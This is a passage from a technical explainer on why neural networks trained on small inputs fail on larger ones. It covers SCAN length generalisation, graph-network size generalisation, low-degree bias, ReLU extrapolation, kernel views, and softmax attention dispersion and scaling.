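| Trained with the end marker, network decides when to stop | 16% | 0% |
| Trained with the end marker, correct length supplied | 18% | 53% |
| Trained without the end marker, correct length supplied | 61% | 58% |

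Nearly all of the transformer's improvement came from preventing it from stopping too early, but this hardly helped the LSTM. Past the training length, the LSTM tended to repeat its last action or output unrelated ones, and its score rose by about 40 percentage points only when the researchers left the end marker out of training. As in the bracket task, learning when to stop also affected the rest of the output.

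The missing phrase also doesn't always make the LSTM fail. Only about 20% of the test commands don't contain it, so to score 61%, the LSTM must have got at least half of the others right.

The effect is much smaller in other tasks. In PCFG SET, Hupkes and colleagues checked how often a wrong answer was contained in the correct one, as it would be if the network had stopped too soon. This was true of 22% of the LSTM's errors, 6% of the convolutional network's and 8% of the transformer's.

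Newman and colleagues also trained networks to translate German sentences whose English versions had at most ten words. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The LSTM scored 25 on sentences of familiar length and less than 2 on longer ones. Choosing the best length for each answer raised the score on longer sentences to 4.6, and training without the marker raised it to 5.1.

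A classifier with a single output doesn't have to determine when to stop, because it processes the whole input and then outputs one label. Early stopping therefore can't explain why transformers fail to recognise odd numbers of 1s in long strings, or why image networks mistake mixed rows of seven squares for single-colour ones. A classifier can still learn to depend on position in other ways. For instance, the transformers received a code for each symbol's position, and no training string was long enough to include position 41.

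### Results from 2025 and 2026

SCAN's length split remains hard for ordinary networks, even after extensive pretraining on text. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two language models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on this split. They first fine-tuned the models to reproduce each correct answer token by token. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the models generate whole answers and receive a reward for good ones.

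The other benchmarks in the table require a model to translate English into logical formulas (COGS) or database queries (CFQ and GeoQuery). For reinforcement learning, the table gives results for the better of two reward schemes.

| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, with reinforcement learning | Qwen, fine-tuned | Qwen, with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9% | 23.4% | 18.4% | 22.7% |
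| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.2% | 46.2% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4% | 52.5% | 73.7% | 77.9% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 83.9% | 82.1% | 83.2% |
| CFQ, new combinations | 81.1% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 80.8% |

The fine-tuned Llama, with eight billion weights, did slightly worse on SCAN than the small LSTM from 2017. Reinforcement learning helped most on outputs of 24 to 26 actions, and accuracy fell on longer outputs. It seems mainly to have made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, because the fine-tuned Llama also produced a correct answer 24% of the time when given ten attempts. That 24% is not far above the share of test commands that don't contain the missing phrase, although Fu and Liu don't break down their results by phrase.

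Stopping too early probably isn't Llama's main problem. After reinforcement learning, its answers matched the correct pattern of actions at 92% of positions on average. If it had usually stopped at 22 actions, that figure would be much lower, because many correct answers have 30 or more.

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, studied a method that trains a network on a long series of small invented languages. For each new language, the network gets 14 example translations and has to translate more strings. A transformer trained this way scored 95.2% on the standard test and an LSTM scored 87.8%, but neither was trained on strings or translations longer than eight tokens.

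After producing eight correct tokens of a longer answer, the networks stopped with a probability of at least 98%. A further test avoided this problem by using longer inputs whose translations still fit into eight tokens. The transformer's accuracy fell from 64.5% on inputs of eight tokens to 16.3% on inputs of nine, whereas a constant error rate per token would have given about 61%. The transformer could still process longer inputs, since it reproduced at least 85% of the given examples with nine or ten input tokens, but it failed when it had to apply the rules to new ones.

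*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) introduces MIRAGE, a system that scores over 99% on all of SCAN's splits, including the length split. MIRAGE combines a small transformer with a conventional program that extracts the rules of the language from examples and lists them for the transformer. The transformer carries out one step of the translation, the program replaces the finished part with a single placeholder, and the transformer then processes the shortened command. The transformer's training inputs had at most two levels of nesting. A more deeply nested command takes more passes, but no single pass has to resolve the whole command. Scratchpads, the intermediate steps that some models write out before answering, also divide a long problem into short ones.

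## Why does fitting small inputs leave the answer on large ones undecided?

Training changes a network's weights only to reduce its errors on the training examples. If those examples are all small, two settings of the weights that give the same answers on all small inputs have the same training error, even if only one of them is also right on large inputs.

In the example of red and blue squares, the training rows had one or two squares. On those rows, the rule "both colours are present" gives the same labels as "the average colour is midway between red and blue". The two rules disagree only on larger rows, such as six red squares and one blue.

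Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024), in *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, write the goal of training in a form that makes the gap visible. Minimising the usual loss for classifiers, the cross-entropy, amounts to minimising

average over x drawn from p(x) of D( p(y | x), q(y | x) )

Here q(y | x) is the probability the network gives to label y for input x, and D measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct ones. Each input counts in proportion to p(x). A seven-object scene has p(x) = 0, so the network can answer it in any way without changing the total.

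Müller and colleagues tested this by training 100 small networks on only two examples, with the answer 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. The networks differed only in their random seeds. All of them did well on the two training inputs, but they gave widely different answers for inputs between 0 and 1. Adding a little random noise to the training inputs made the networks agree much more.

An interpolating solution is a setting of the weights with which the network answers every training example correctly. When there are many, the network's answers on larger inputs depend on the architecture, the starting weights and the training method. The architecture alone can determine some of these answers. For example, if it makes the network give the same answer wherever an object appears, the network doesn't need training examples for every position.

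### Counting edges after training on triangles

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, and a node's degree is the number of edges that meet there. In a graph neural network, each node repeatedly updates its own list of numbers using those of its neighbours. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2021), in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*, begin with a network of one layer that has to count the edges in a graph. If we merge two of its constants into one, it computes

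output = sum over all nodes of (a + w · degree)

Every edge adds one to the degree of two nodes, so the degrees add up to twice the number of edges. With a = 0 and w = 0.5, the network is therefore correct for every graph.

Suppose the network trains only on triangles. A triangle has three nodes of degree 2 and three edges, so the network is correct whenever 3(a + 2w) = 3, or a + 2w = 1. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this. The test graph has seven nodes, each joined to the other six, and therefore 21 edges. The network's output on this graph is 7(a + 6w).

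| a | w | Output for the triangle (correct: 3) | Output for the seven-node graph (correct: 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 18.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 21 |

The first solution counts only nodes, which works because a triangle has as many nodes as edges. The second has the smallest value of a² + w², and training reaches it if both weights start at zero.

Starting from random weights doesn't help. Each training step on triangles changes w twice as much as it changes a, so 2a − w keeps its starting value. The correct solution has 2a − w = −0.5, so training can reach it only if the random starting weights already satisfy that equation, which has probability zero.

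Engineers often penalise large weights to make training pick a simpler solution, but this doesn't always lead to the correct one. A penalty on the squares of the weights leads towards the wrong solution in the second row of the table. A penalty on their absolute values favours the correct solution for triangles, but it favours counting nodes if the training graphs have more than twice as many nodes as edges.

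The error here comes from a change in the ratio of nodes to edges, not from the larger number of nodes. If all training graphs have r nodes per edge, the error on a test graph with N nodes and E edges is a(N − rE). Triangles have one node per edge (r = 1), as does a ring of seven nodes, so every solution that fits triangles also counts the ring's edges correctly. A chain of three nodes has only two edges, and most of these solutions miscount them even though the chain has no more nodes than a triangle.

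So adding rings of a thousand different sizes to the training set would constrain a and w no more than the triangles already do. One extra example with a different ratio, such as two nodes joined by a single edge, forces a = 0 and w = 0.5.

### Unfamiliar neighbourhoods

Deeper graph networks use more information about a node than its degree. Yehudai and colleagues describe this information with d-patterns. A node's 0-pattern is its own feature, such as its colour. Its d-pattern consists of its (d − 1)-pattern and the number of neighbours with each (d − 1)-pattern. If all nodes have the same feature, the 1-pattern is the node's degree, and the 2-pattern adds the number of neighbours with each degree.

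A network with d layers gives the same output for any two nodes with the same d-pattern. For any finite set of d-patterns and any choice of outputs, some network with d + 2 layers gives each pattern its chosen output. Fitting the patterns in small graphs therefore does not limit what a network with d + 2 layers can output for a new pattern.

Yehudai and colleagues use this to prove that bad solutions exist. Suppose a network with d layers can solve a task for all graphs, and every test graph contains a node whose d-pattern never occurs in training. Then another network, with at most d + 3 layers, is perfect on the training graphs but has an arbitrarily large error on every test graph. They construct it by adding a signal to the correct network. The signal is zero for patterns seen in training and positive for unseen ones, and they use it to corrupt the final answer.

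A related theorem covers tasks with a separate answer for each node. For any set of d-patterns that makes up less than a small share ε of the nodes in training, some network is wrong on every node in that set and right on all others. Its training error is therefore below ε, but if the same patterns make up 90% of the nodes in large graphs, its error there is 90%.

Almost any flexible model has bad solutions like these, and the theorems don't show that training leads to them. Yehudai and colleagues tested whether it does by training networks on several tasks, using random graphs of 40 to 50 nodes in which any two nodes were joined with probability 0.3. In some tasks, the correct answer was the output of another network with fixed random weights, called the teacher, which guarantees that a solution for all sizes exists.

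They then tested the networks on graphs of 100 nodes. If the probability of an edge stays at 0.3, the average degree roughly doubles. If it falls to 0.15, the average degree stays about the same and only the number of nodes changes. The table shows the average loss of three-layer networks.

| Task | 100 nodes, degree doubled | 100 nodes, degree about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Give the degree of each node | 348 | 0.0012 |
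| Count the edges | 1,800,000 | 5.1 |
| Match the teacher for each node | 3,500 | 0.02 |
| Match the teacher for the whole graph | 18,000 | 0.04 |

Every average in the middle column is smaller than its standard deviation, so a few terrible runs probably account for much of each average. Even so, the columns differ by at least a factor of 100,000. Unfamiliar neighbourhoods did far more harm than extra nodes with familiar neighbourhoods, which did little. Edge counting still got somewhat worse with familiar degrees, from an error below 0.15 on graphs of the training size.

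Extra layers made the problem worse. In a task about finding the largest group of nodes that are all joined to each other, going from one layer to three raised the loss by about a quarter when the local density matched that of the training graphs. When the density was higher than in training, the same change raised the loss of one kind of network almost sixfold. This fits the theory, because 2-patterns and 3-patterns divide nodes into many more types than degrees do, so more types are missing from the training set.

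### Size as a clue to the answer

Yehudai and colleagues also used seven collections of real graphs, three from social networks and four from molecular biology. Each collection had two possible labels. They trained on the smallest half of the graphs in each collection and tested on the largest tenth. They measured how much the 2-patterns of small and large graphs differed, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The last column shows how common the small graphs' majority label is in each group.

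| Collection | Difference in patterns | Accuracy on small graphs | Accuracy on large graphs | Majority label: small, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer | 1 | 56.5% | 41.1% | 55%, 35% |
| Twitch | 1 | 69.7% | 60.5% | 61%, 42% |
| IMDB | 0.99 | 63.2% | 55.9% | 51%, 44% |
| Proteins | 0.48 | 75.4% | 76.0% | 58%, 10% |
| NCI1 | 0.16 | 75.5% | 65.9% | 62%, 19% |
| NCI109 | 0.16 | 78.4% | 68.9% | 62%, 21% |
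| D&D | 0.15 | 71.1% | 76.3% | 65%, 20% |

The social networks fit the theory. Their large graphs had completely different patterns from the small ones, and accuracy on them was lower. The biological collections fit it less well. Accuracy fell by almost ten points on NCI1 and NCI109, where the patterns hardly changed, but didn't fall on Proteins, where they changed more.

The labels may explain some of this. In all seven collections, the majority label among small graphs is the minority label among large ones, and in the biological collections the reversal is extreme. A network that favors the more common label in training will favor the less common one on large graphs. But if the balance of labels already shifts with size within the smaller half, a network can also learn to use size as a clue, which might help it on larger graphs. The published accuracies can't separate these effects from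 the effect of unfamiliar patterns.

The size of an input can be a misleading clue to its answer even when the data is not badly designed. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained the 2018 language model BERT on logic puzzles made of facts, rules of the form "if A and B, then C", and a statement to prove or reject. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer. Puzzles with many rules therefore tend to have the answer "true", so a network can be right more than half the time by counting the rules, without any reasoning.

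BERT was nearly perfect on new puzzles from the same generator but much worse on puzzles from a different generator, although both used the same rules of logic. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it had learned statistical clues of this sort. They also found that removing all such clues from the data at the same time isn't feasible.

The matching rule has the same problem. In random rows, a matching pair becomes more likely with each added object, so a network can use the number of objects as a shortcut. Balancing "yes" and "no" answers at each size would remove the shortcut, but the answer for one-object rows is always "no", so the only complete fix is to leave those rows out.

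### A preference for low-degree functions

More than one solution fits the examples, but the one a network learns isn't random. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) looked for a pattern in what networks do on inputs left out of training. Their inputs were made of features that are either on or off.

Any function of such features can be written as a sum of products, and its degree is the largest number of features multiplied together in one product. For example, x₁ + x₂ has degree 1 and x₁x₂x₃ has degree 3. Abbe and colleagues found that several kinds of network, including some transformers, tend to learn the function that fits the training data with as little weight as possible on high-degree products. Other networks, including some trained with larger learning rates, did so only approximately. Based on this finding,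 they also developed a curriculum that introduces training inputs in stages.

This preference is disastrous for parity, the task of deciding whether the number of active features is odd. Let s be the number of active features, and suppose that training includes all inputs with s up to 3. The correct output is 1 if s is odd and 0 if it is even. There is exactly one function of degree 3 or less that fits these inputs:

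f(s) = C(s, 1) − 2C(s, 2) + 4C(s, 3)

C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the s active features, which is also the number of k-feature products that are switched on.

| Active features | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct output | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| f(s) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 25 | 56 | 105 |

A classifier that outputs "odd" whenever f(s) is above ½ is correct on every input with up to three active features, but it outputs "odd" for every larger input too. It would score 100% on a test where every input has seven active features and 0% on one where every input has six. A test of parity therefore has to include both odd and even sizes.

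The same preference does far less damage to the matching rule. Suppose the training rows cover every arrangement of up to three objects over seven places. The lowest-degree function that fits them adds 1 for each matching pair and subtracts 2 for each group of three objects of the same kind. With three identical objects, this gives 3 − 2 = 1, as it should. On rows of seven, the function gives 0 if there is no match, and at least 1 if there is a match and no kind appears more than three times.

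The classifier fails only when four or more objects are of the same kind. Four identical objects contain six pairs and four groups of three, which gives 6 − 2 × 4 = −2, so the classifier answers "no". Only about 3% of random seven-object rows with a match contain that many objects of one kind. If low degree alone guided training, a network that learned the matching rule on three objects would be almost perfect on seven.

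But transformers don't always show this preference. *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample based on the logical AND, where the answer is "yes" only if every bit is 1. Certain bits are always 1 in the training examples. A low-degree solution ignores these bits, because including them would raise the degree without improving the fit, so it gives the wrong answer when one of them changes to 0. The transformers took these bits into account and answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues propose that transformers instead favour rules with a short program in RASP-L, a language built from operations that transformers can carry out easily.

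### Straight lines beyond the training range

Low degree describes functions of on-off features. For inputs that vary continuously, or for a total that grows with the number of parts, the shape of a network's individual units matters more. The most common unit, the ReLU, outputs zero up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line. A network of such units computes a function made of straight pieces joined at bends, and the final piece continues forever.

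Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a simple ReLU network approaches a straight line in every direction away from the origin. Such a network can learn a linear rule if the training data are varied enough, but its predictions for most other rules are wrong outside the training range.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. All fitted this range almost exactly. Beyond it, the ReLU network continued with a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it gave about 27 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs level off at both ends, flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

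GELU units, which are common in transformers, are smooth versions of ReLU units. A single GELU unit rises on one side and flattens on the other. The trained network contained units that rose in opposite directions, so its output rose in nearly straight lines on both sides. At x = 200, it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

The function |x|, which turns negative numbers positive, consists of two straight pieces that meet at zero. A ReLU network trained on a range around zero extrapolates it with almost no error. Rocha and colleagues conclude from this that, to extrapolate, a network must be able to represent the rule exactly and its training range must include every bend. Training on three teeth of a 50-tooth sawtooth fails the second condition, because the data contain no information about the other 47.

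One example for compositional inputs is the number of pairs of objects in a scene, which is 0, 1 and 3 for scenes of one, two and three objects. A straight line through the last two points gives 11 pairs for seven objects, whereas the correct number is 21. A network that followed this line would be badly wrong if it had to report the number of pairs, but right if it only had to say whether there are more than two, because 11 and 21 both are. A classifier can often be right without representing the rule exactly, although Rocha and colleagues argue that networks generalise outside their training distribution only if they do represent it exactly.

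A network can fail to extrapolate even a linear rule if some of its units were inactive during training. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, trained a network of six ReLU units to compute 2x + 1 for x between 0 and 1.98. The test error fell steadily when all six thresholds started inside this range, but remained higher when one started at 2. That unit output zero for every training example, so training never changed its weights. On inputs above 2, it switched on and added its untrained output to the answer. The same would happen with a unit that responds only to scenes of more than three objects if no training scene had that many.

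Classifiers don't always extend a line, however. Rocha and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Kang and colleagues in which the outputs of large image and text networks moved closer to a constant as the inputs got further from the training data. This constant was close to the best answer a network could give without using the input. Normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within bounds, are one likely reason for this shift. If it happened on large scenes, the network would tend to give the same default answer to all of them.

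### Comparing new inputs with old ones

Pedro Domingos drew a much broader conclusion in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). A kernel machine stores its training examples, measures how similar a new input is to each of them, and adds up their contributions. On this view, networks don't discover rules, and there is no reason to expect them to work far from their training data.

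The theorem behind this claim follows from how training works. Each step changes the weights to correct the errors on the training examples, and this also shifts the output for every other input. The shift at a new input x due to training example xₙ depends on how far the two outputs respond to the same weights. The kernel measures this overlap:

K(x, xₙ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xₙ)

Here f is the network's output, and ∇f(x) lists how much that output changes when each weight changes slightly. If we add up all the shifts during training, the final output equals the starting output plus a contribution from every training example. Domingos assumed infinitely small training steps. Guo and colleagues extended the result, for the average output and with a small error term, to practical methods such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam.

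Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, tested the conclusion on a task that a simple rule solves. The input is a row of 128 pixels with an even number of marks. The network has to fill in the pixels between the first and second marks, between the third and fourth, and so on. A pixel's correct value depends on whether the number of marks up to it is odd or even, so the task is a form of parity.

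Courtois and colleagues trained networks on 10,000 rows of pixels with ten marks each, out of more than 10¹⁴ possible rows, and tested them on rows with twenty marks. They designed one network's structure around the correct procedure, which combines the pixels two at a time. With at least eight channels per layer, this network learned the procedure and had an error of about 10⁻⁷ on the twenty-mark rows, where a low-degree solution would have failed.

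Small changes to the design made training fail. Two channels are enough to represent the correct solution, but with fewer than eight, training reached it only when the starting weights were already close to it. Widening one of the filters also stopped the training from converging. A larger network with extra layers converged to an approximate solution, with errors of about 10⁻⁴ on four marks, 10⁻³ on ten and 10⁻² on twenty.

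The training method also mattered. On a simpler version of the task, plain gradient descent led to a perfect solution for rows with two marks. With more marks, the networks became less accurate on rows outside the training set, but changing to Adam fixed this.

Courtois and colleagues see these results as support for Domingos, since only a carefully built network learned the rule. That seems too strong, because the theorem applies equally to a network that learns the correct procedure and one that doesn't, so it can't explain the failure. The theorem doesn't specify how similar a large input is to the small ones, and the network's answer depends on that similarity.

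Guo and colleagues' experiments support the same point. In one, a network learned a square wave, which jumps between two values. Inputs just before and just after a jump are almost equal, but their similarity in the trained network's kernel was very low. Similarity in the kernel depends on what the network has learned, so a seven-object scene could in principle be very similar to a three-object scene with the same answer. In another experiment, they trained a network on the handwritten digits 0 to 4. These digits formed separate groups in the kernel's space, but the digits 5 to 9 did not. The kernel view is useful for detecting such failures, but the theorem doesn't predict which inputs will cause them.

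### Adding up familiar combinations

A more specific theory starts with the parts of the input. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, studied kernel machines in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. They proved that such a model's answer is always a sum:

f(x) = sum of f_J(x_J) over all familiar combinations J

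J stands for a part of the input, or a group of parts, that also occurred together in some training example. x_J stands for those parts of the input, and f_J for a value the model has learned for them. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. The model can memorise any training set because each familiar input can have its own value. A new combination has no such value, so the model must build its answer from smaller combinations.

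When an input has only two parts, the model's answer for an unfamiliar pair is f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), so it can't judge whether the two parts are the same. Suppose that the pairs AA, BB, AB and BA are all unfamiliar. The answers for AA and BB add up to the same total as the answers for AB and BA, because both totals consist of f₁(A), f₁(B), f₂(A) and f₂(B). The model therefore can't score both AA and BB above a threshold and both AB and BA below it.

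The matching rule requires this comparison. A kernel machine of this kind can apply the rule only to pairs whose values it has learned, and it needs examples of every kind of pair in every pair of positions.

A model that adds up learned values can get new inputs wrong even when it could express the correct rule. In one task, each input had two parts, each part had a hidden number from −4 to 4, and the model had to add the two numbers. The training set contained all pairs in which at least one number was 0. The model learned these perfectly, but it stored part of what it learned in values for whole pairs, which didn't help with new pairs. Its answers to new pairs were therefore too close to zero. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. In the example they work out, the answers were two thirds of the correct sum, so 3 + 4 came out as about 4.7. The leak shrinks with a larger training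 set.

They found the same distortion in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers trained on pairs of images. For convolutional networks reading two handwritten digits, the distortion was worse when the digits were closer together, because the network represented the pair more as a single unit. Spacing can therefore affect both how easily a network reads each object and whether it generalises to new combinations.

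Shortcuts are the other source of error. In another task, a context signal determined which of two features the network should use. The training set left out one quarter of the feature combinations, so the context alone correctly predicted two thirds of the training labels. Predictions from context alone were always wrong on the omitted combinations, and the deep networks did worse than chance on them.

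Lippl and Stachenfeld studied inputs with a fixed number of parts and left variable length to future work. But their theorem also covers the row of seven places if "empty" counts as one of the things a place can contain. Training rows have at most three objects, so a full row of seven shares only single objects, pairs and groups of three with them. The model's answer for the full row must then be a sum of values for 7 objects, 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. For a row of three objects, the sum includes values for 3 objects, 3 pairs and 1 group of three, plus values for combinations that include empty places. Small errors in the pair values that cancel out in the training rows can add up over the full row.

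## What does a larger input change inside the network?

A network can learn a rule that works on small scenes and still fail on larger ones, because the extra parts change the activations its layers pass to each other. The later layers learned to use the activations that small scenes produce, and training doesn't guarantee that they will respond correctly to activations outside that range.

Suppose a network has to tell whether a scene contains a blue object. Its first layers give each blue object a score of 1. Other objects get 0.1 rather than 0 because the detector isn't perfect. The network then combines the scores into one number, a step called pooling, and answers "yes" if that number is above a threshold.

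| Scene | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 objects, none blue | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 objects, one blue | 0.40 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 7 objects, none blue | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 7 objects, one blue | 0.23 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 7 objects, two blue | 0.36 | 2.5 | 1 |

Suppose training on one to three objects puts the threshold halfway between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes". For the mean, that is 0.25. One blue object makes up a third of a mean over three objects but only a seventh of a mean over seven, so the network wrongly answers "no" for the larger scene. For the sum, the threshold is 0.65, because a blue object alone gives 1 and three other objects give 0.3. Seven objects that aren't blue add up to 0.7, so the network wrongly answers "yes". The maximum gives the right answer at both sizes, but it can't distinguish one blue object from two.

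The mean also causes a problem for the matching rule. *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) points out that a mean keeps proportions but loses exact counts, because it stays the same when every element occurs k times as often. If each object's vector describes only its colour and shape, a scene of three different objects has the same mean as a scene with two of each of those objects. No later layer can distinguish the two scenes, even though the correct answer is "no" for the first and "yes" for the second.

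Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *On Transferring Transferability*, turn this into a general condition. They first choose which larger inputs count as equivalent to a smaller one. A larger input might repeat every part of the smaller one equally often, which leaves the mean unchanged, or add empty places, which leaves the sum unchanged. They prove that a network's behaviour carries over between sizes if the network respects the chosen equivalence and its output varies continuously. The equivalence also has to suit the task. Repeating objects is wrong for the matching rule because it creates matches, but adding empty places is harmless.

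The effect of averaging also depends on what the network averages over. Image networks often average over positions in the picture, and a picture of fixed size has the same number of positions however many objects it shows. This average behaves like a sum over objects, so adding objects doesn't shrink each one's contribution. Dilution therefore doesn't directly explain why convolutional networks mistook long mixed rows of squares for single-colour ones.

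In graph networks, each node pools the vectors of its neighbours. *A Graphop Analysis of Graph Neural Networks on Sparse Graphs* (2026) notes that a sum over neighbours can grow without limit as graphs grow, while dividing it by the number of nodes in the whole graph pushes it towards zero if each node has few neighbours. When Yehudai and colleagues doubled the average number of neighbours, a sum over neighbours roughly doubled at each layer, so the numbers could be about eight times as large after three layers, which probably contributed to the very large losses in that test.

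### Attention spreads out

Softmax attention, the kind that most transformers use, is a mean with adjustable weights. The network computes a score eᵢ for each part, and the weight of that part is

weightᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / (exp(e₁) + … + exp(eₙ))

The weights are positive and sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the parts' vectors. The next table shows the weight of a single relevant object when its score is higher than the others, which all have equal scores.

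| Objects | Same score as the others | 1 higher | 3 higher | 6 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.985 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.80 |

The relevant object's score doesn't change, but each extra object adds a term to the softmax denominator. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the scores stay within fixed limits, every attention weight must shrink towards zero as the number of objects grows, which is called attention dispersion.

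The proof is short. Let m be the lowest possible score and M the highest. The numerator is at most exp(M), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m), so

weightᵢ ≤ exp(M − m) / n

The difference M − m is fixed, so the right-hand side goes to zero as n grows. Veličković and colleagues show that such bounds exist in every layer of a transformer with a finite vocabulary, because there are only finitely many input vectors, a continuous layer maps a bounded range to a bounded range, and a weighted average stays within the range of the vectors it averages.

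If an input has a single A among enough Bs, the weight of the A becomes too small for the computer's arithmetic to represent, and the network gives the same output as for an input of only Bs. If the two inputs need different answers, the network gets one of them wrong.

How soon this happens depends on M − m, the spread between the highest and lowest scores. Veličković and colleagues measured this spread in Gemma 2B, a small language model from 2024, on about 4,000 tokens of program code. It averaged 5.7 across attention heads (the separate attention computations in a transformer) and reached 14.8 in one of them. In the best case, the relevant part has the highest score and all the others have the lowest. That part then gets more than half of the weight for up to about 300 parts if the spread is 5.7, and for up to more than two million if it is 14.8. With seven parts, a spread of 5.7 would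 give the relevant part 98% of the weight.

Dispersion does no harm if the answer depends on proportions. A plain average shows whether a string of any length has more 1s than 0s, and transformers were good at this task in the experiments of Butoi and colleagues. It is much harder to tell from the average whether the number of 1s is odd, because one extra 1 changes the average of a 500-symbol string by only 0.002.

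The grids used by Ito and colleagues avoided most of the problem because extra distractors filled empty cells without adding terms to the denominator. This may be one reason some of the networks coped with forty distractors.

### How fast accuracy falls

To test the effect on accuracy, Veličković and colleagues trained a network with a single attention head on sets of 5 to 16 items. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. The network had to output the class of the item with the highest priority.

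Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025) repeated the test in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* and added a lookup task, in which the network receives a key and must output the value stored with it.

| Items | Highest priority, original | Highest priority, repeat | Lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| 32 | 97.1% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 96.8% | 94.7% |
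| 1,024 | 53.8% | 78.0% | 67.6% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 44.2% | 38.7% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 20.8% | 17.8% |

Accuracy fell slowly at first as the set grew, though at 16,384 items the original network did little better than guessing, which scores 10%. Doubling the set from 16 to 32 items lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points in the original test and 0.4 in the repeat. Each further doubling up to 128 items also roughly doubled the error rate. If the same pattern held from three objects to seven, an error rate of 2% would rise to about 5%. Dispersion alone therefore can't explain a drop from nearly perfect accuracy to chance between three and seven objects.

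These networks, however, had trained on up to 16 items, so they needed sharp attention to do well. A network trained on three objects might do well enough by scoring the relevant object only 1 higher than the others. That object's weight would then drop from 0.58 with three objects to 0.31 with seven, and the six others together would outweigh it.

Apart from dispersion, the priority test also becomes harder with more items because the highest priorities are closer together. The average gap between the two highest of n random priorities is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.001 for 1,024. A network that always picked the highest score but read the priorities slightly inaccurately would therefore also make about twice as many errors when the set doubled. The lookup task is better evidence that the softmax causes the errors, because one key matches exactly, so there are no near-ties,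 and accuracy still fell at a similar rate.

### Sharpening the weights again

Dividing all scores by a temperature θ below 1 makes the weights more uneven. At a temperature of zero, all the weight goes to the item with the highest score. This is unsafe because in large sets the wrong item sometimes has the highest score.

Veličković and colleagues' adaptive temperature method instead adjusts θ for each input. It measures how evenly the weights are spread, then lowers θ according to a curve fitted to examples. Without retraining, it raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384, but made no difference at 32.

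They also tested the method on thirty algorithms written out as text, such as sorting a list. This time they built it into Gemma 2B during fine-tuning, and it improved results on nearly all of the algorithms, though not on some with very long inputs. They call the method ad hoc and stress that their proof still applies to it.

Another approach makes the scores grow with the size of the input. If the relevant item's score is higher by a, and the network multiplies all scores by c · log n, the item's weight becomes

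nᶜᵃ / (nᶜᵃ + n − 1)

The weight approaches one as n grows if c · a is greater than 1, and zero if c · a is less than 1. If we choose c so that the weight at three objects stays the same, an advantage of 3 gives a weight of 0.97 at seven objects instead of 0.77.

Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, built this kind of size-dependent scaling into language models. The models became better at handling long texts and at finding key information in them. Models that used the scaling from the start generalised best to longer texts, but those that switched to it during or after pretraining gained some of the benefit.

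Researchers have proposed different growth rates for the scaling factor, including the square root of log n and the square of log n. The best rate depends on how many scores are close to the highest one. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) finds that scores resembling independent draws from a normal distribution require the square root of log n, whereas a geometric model of the tokens requires log n. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) derives these rules from one function, which counts how many competitors lie within each distance of the highest score. With too little scaling, attention fails to separate the top competitors, and with too much, it collapses onto very few of them.

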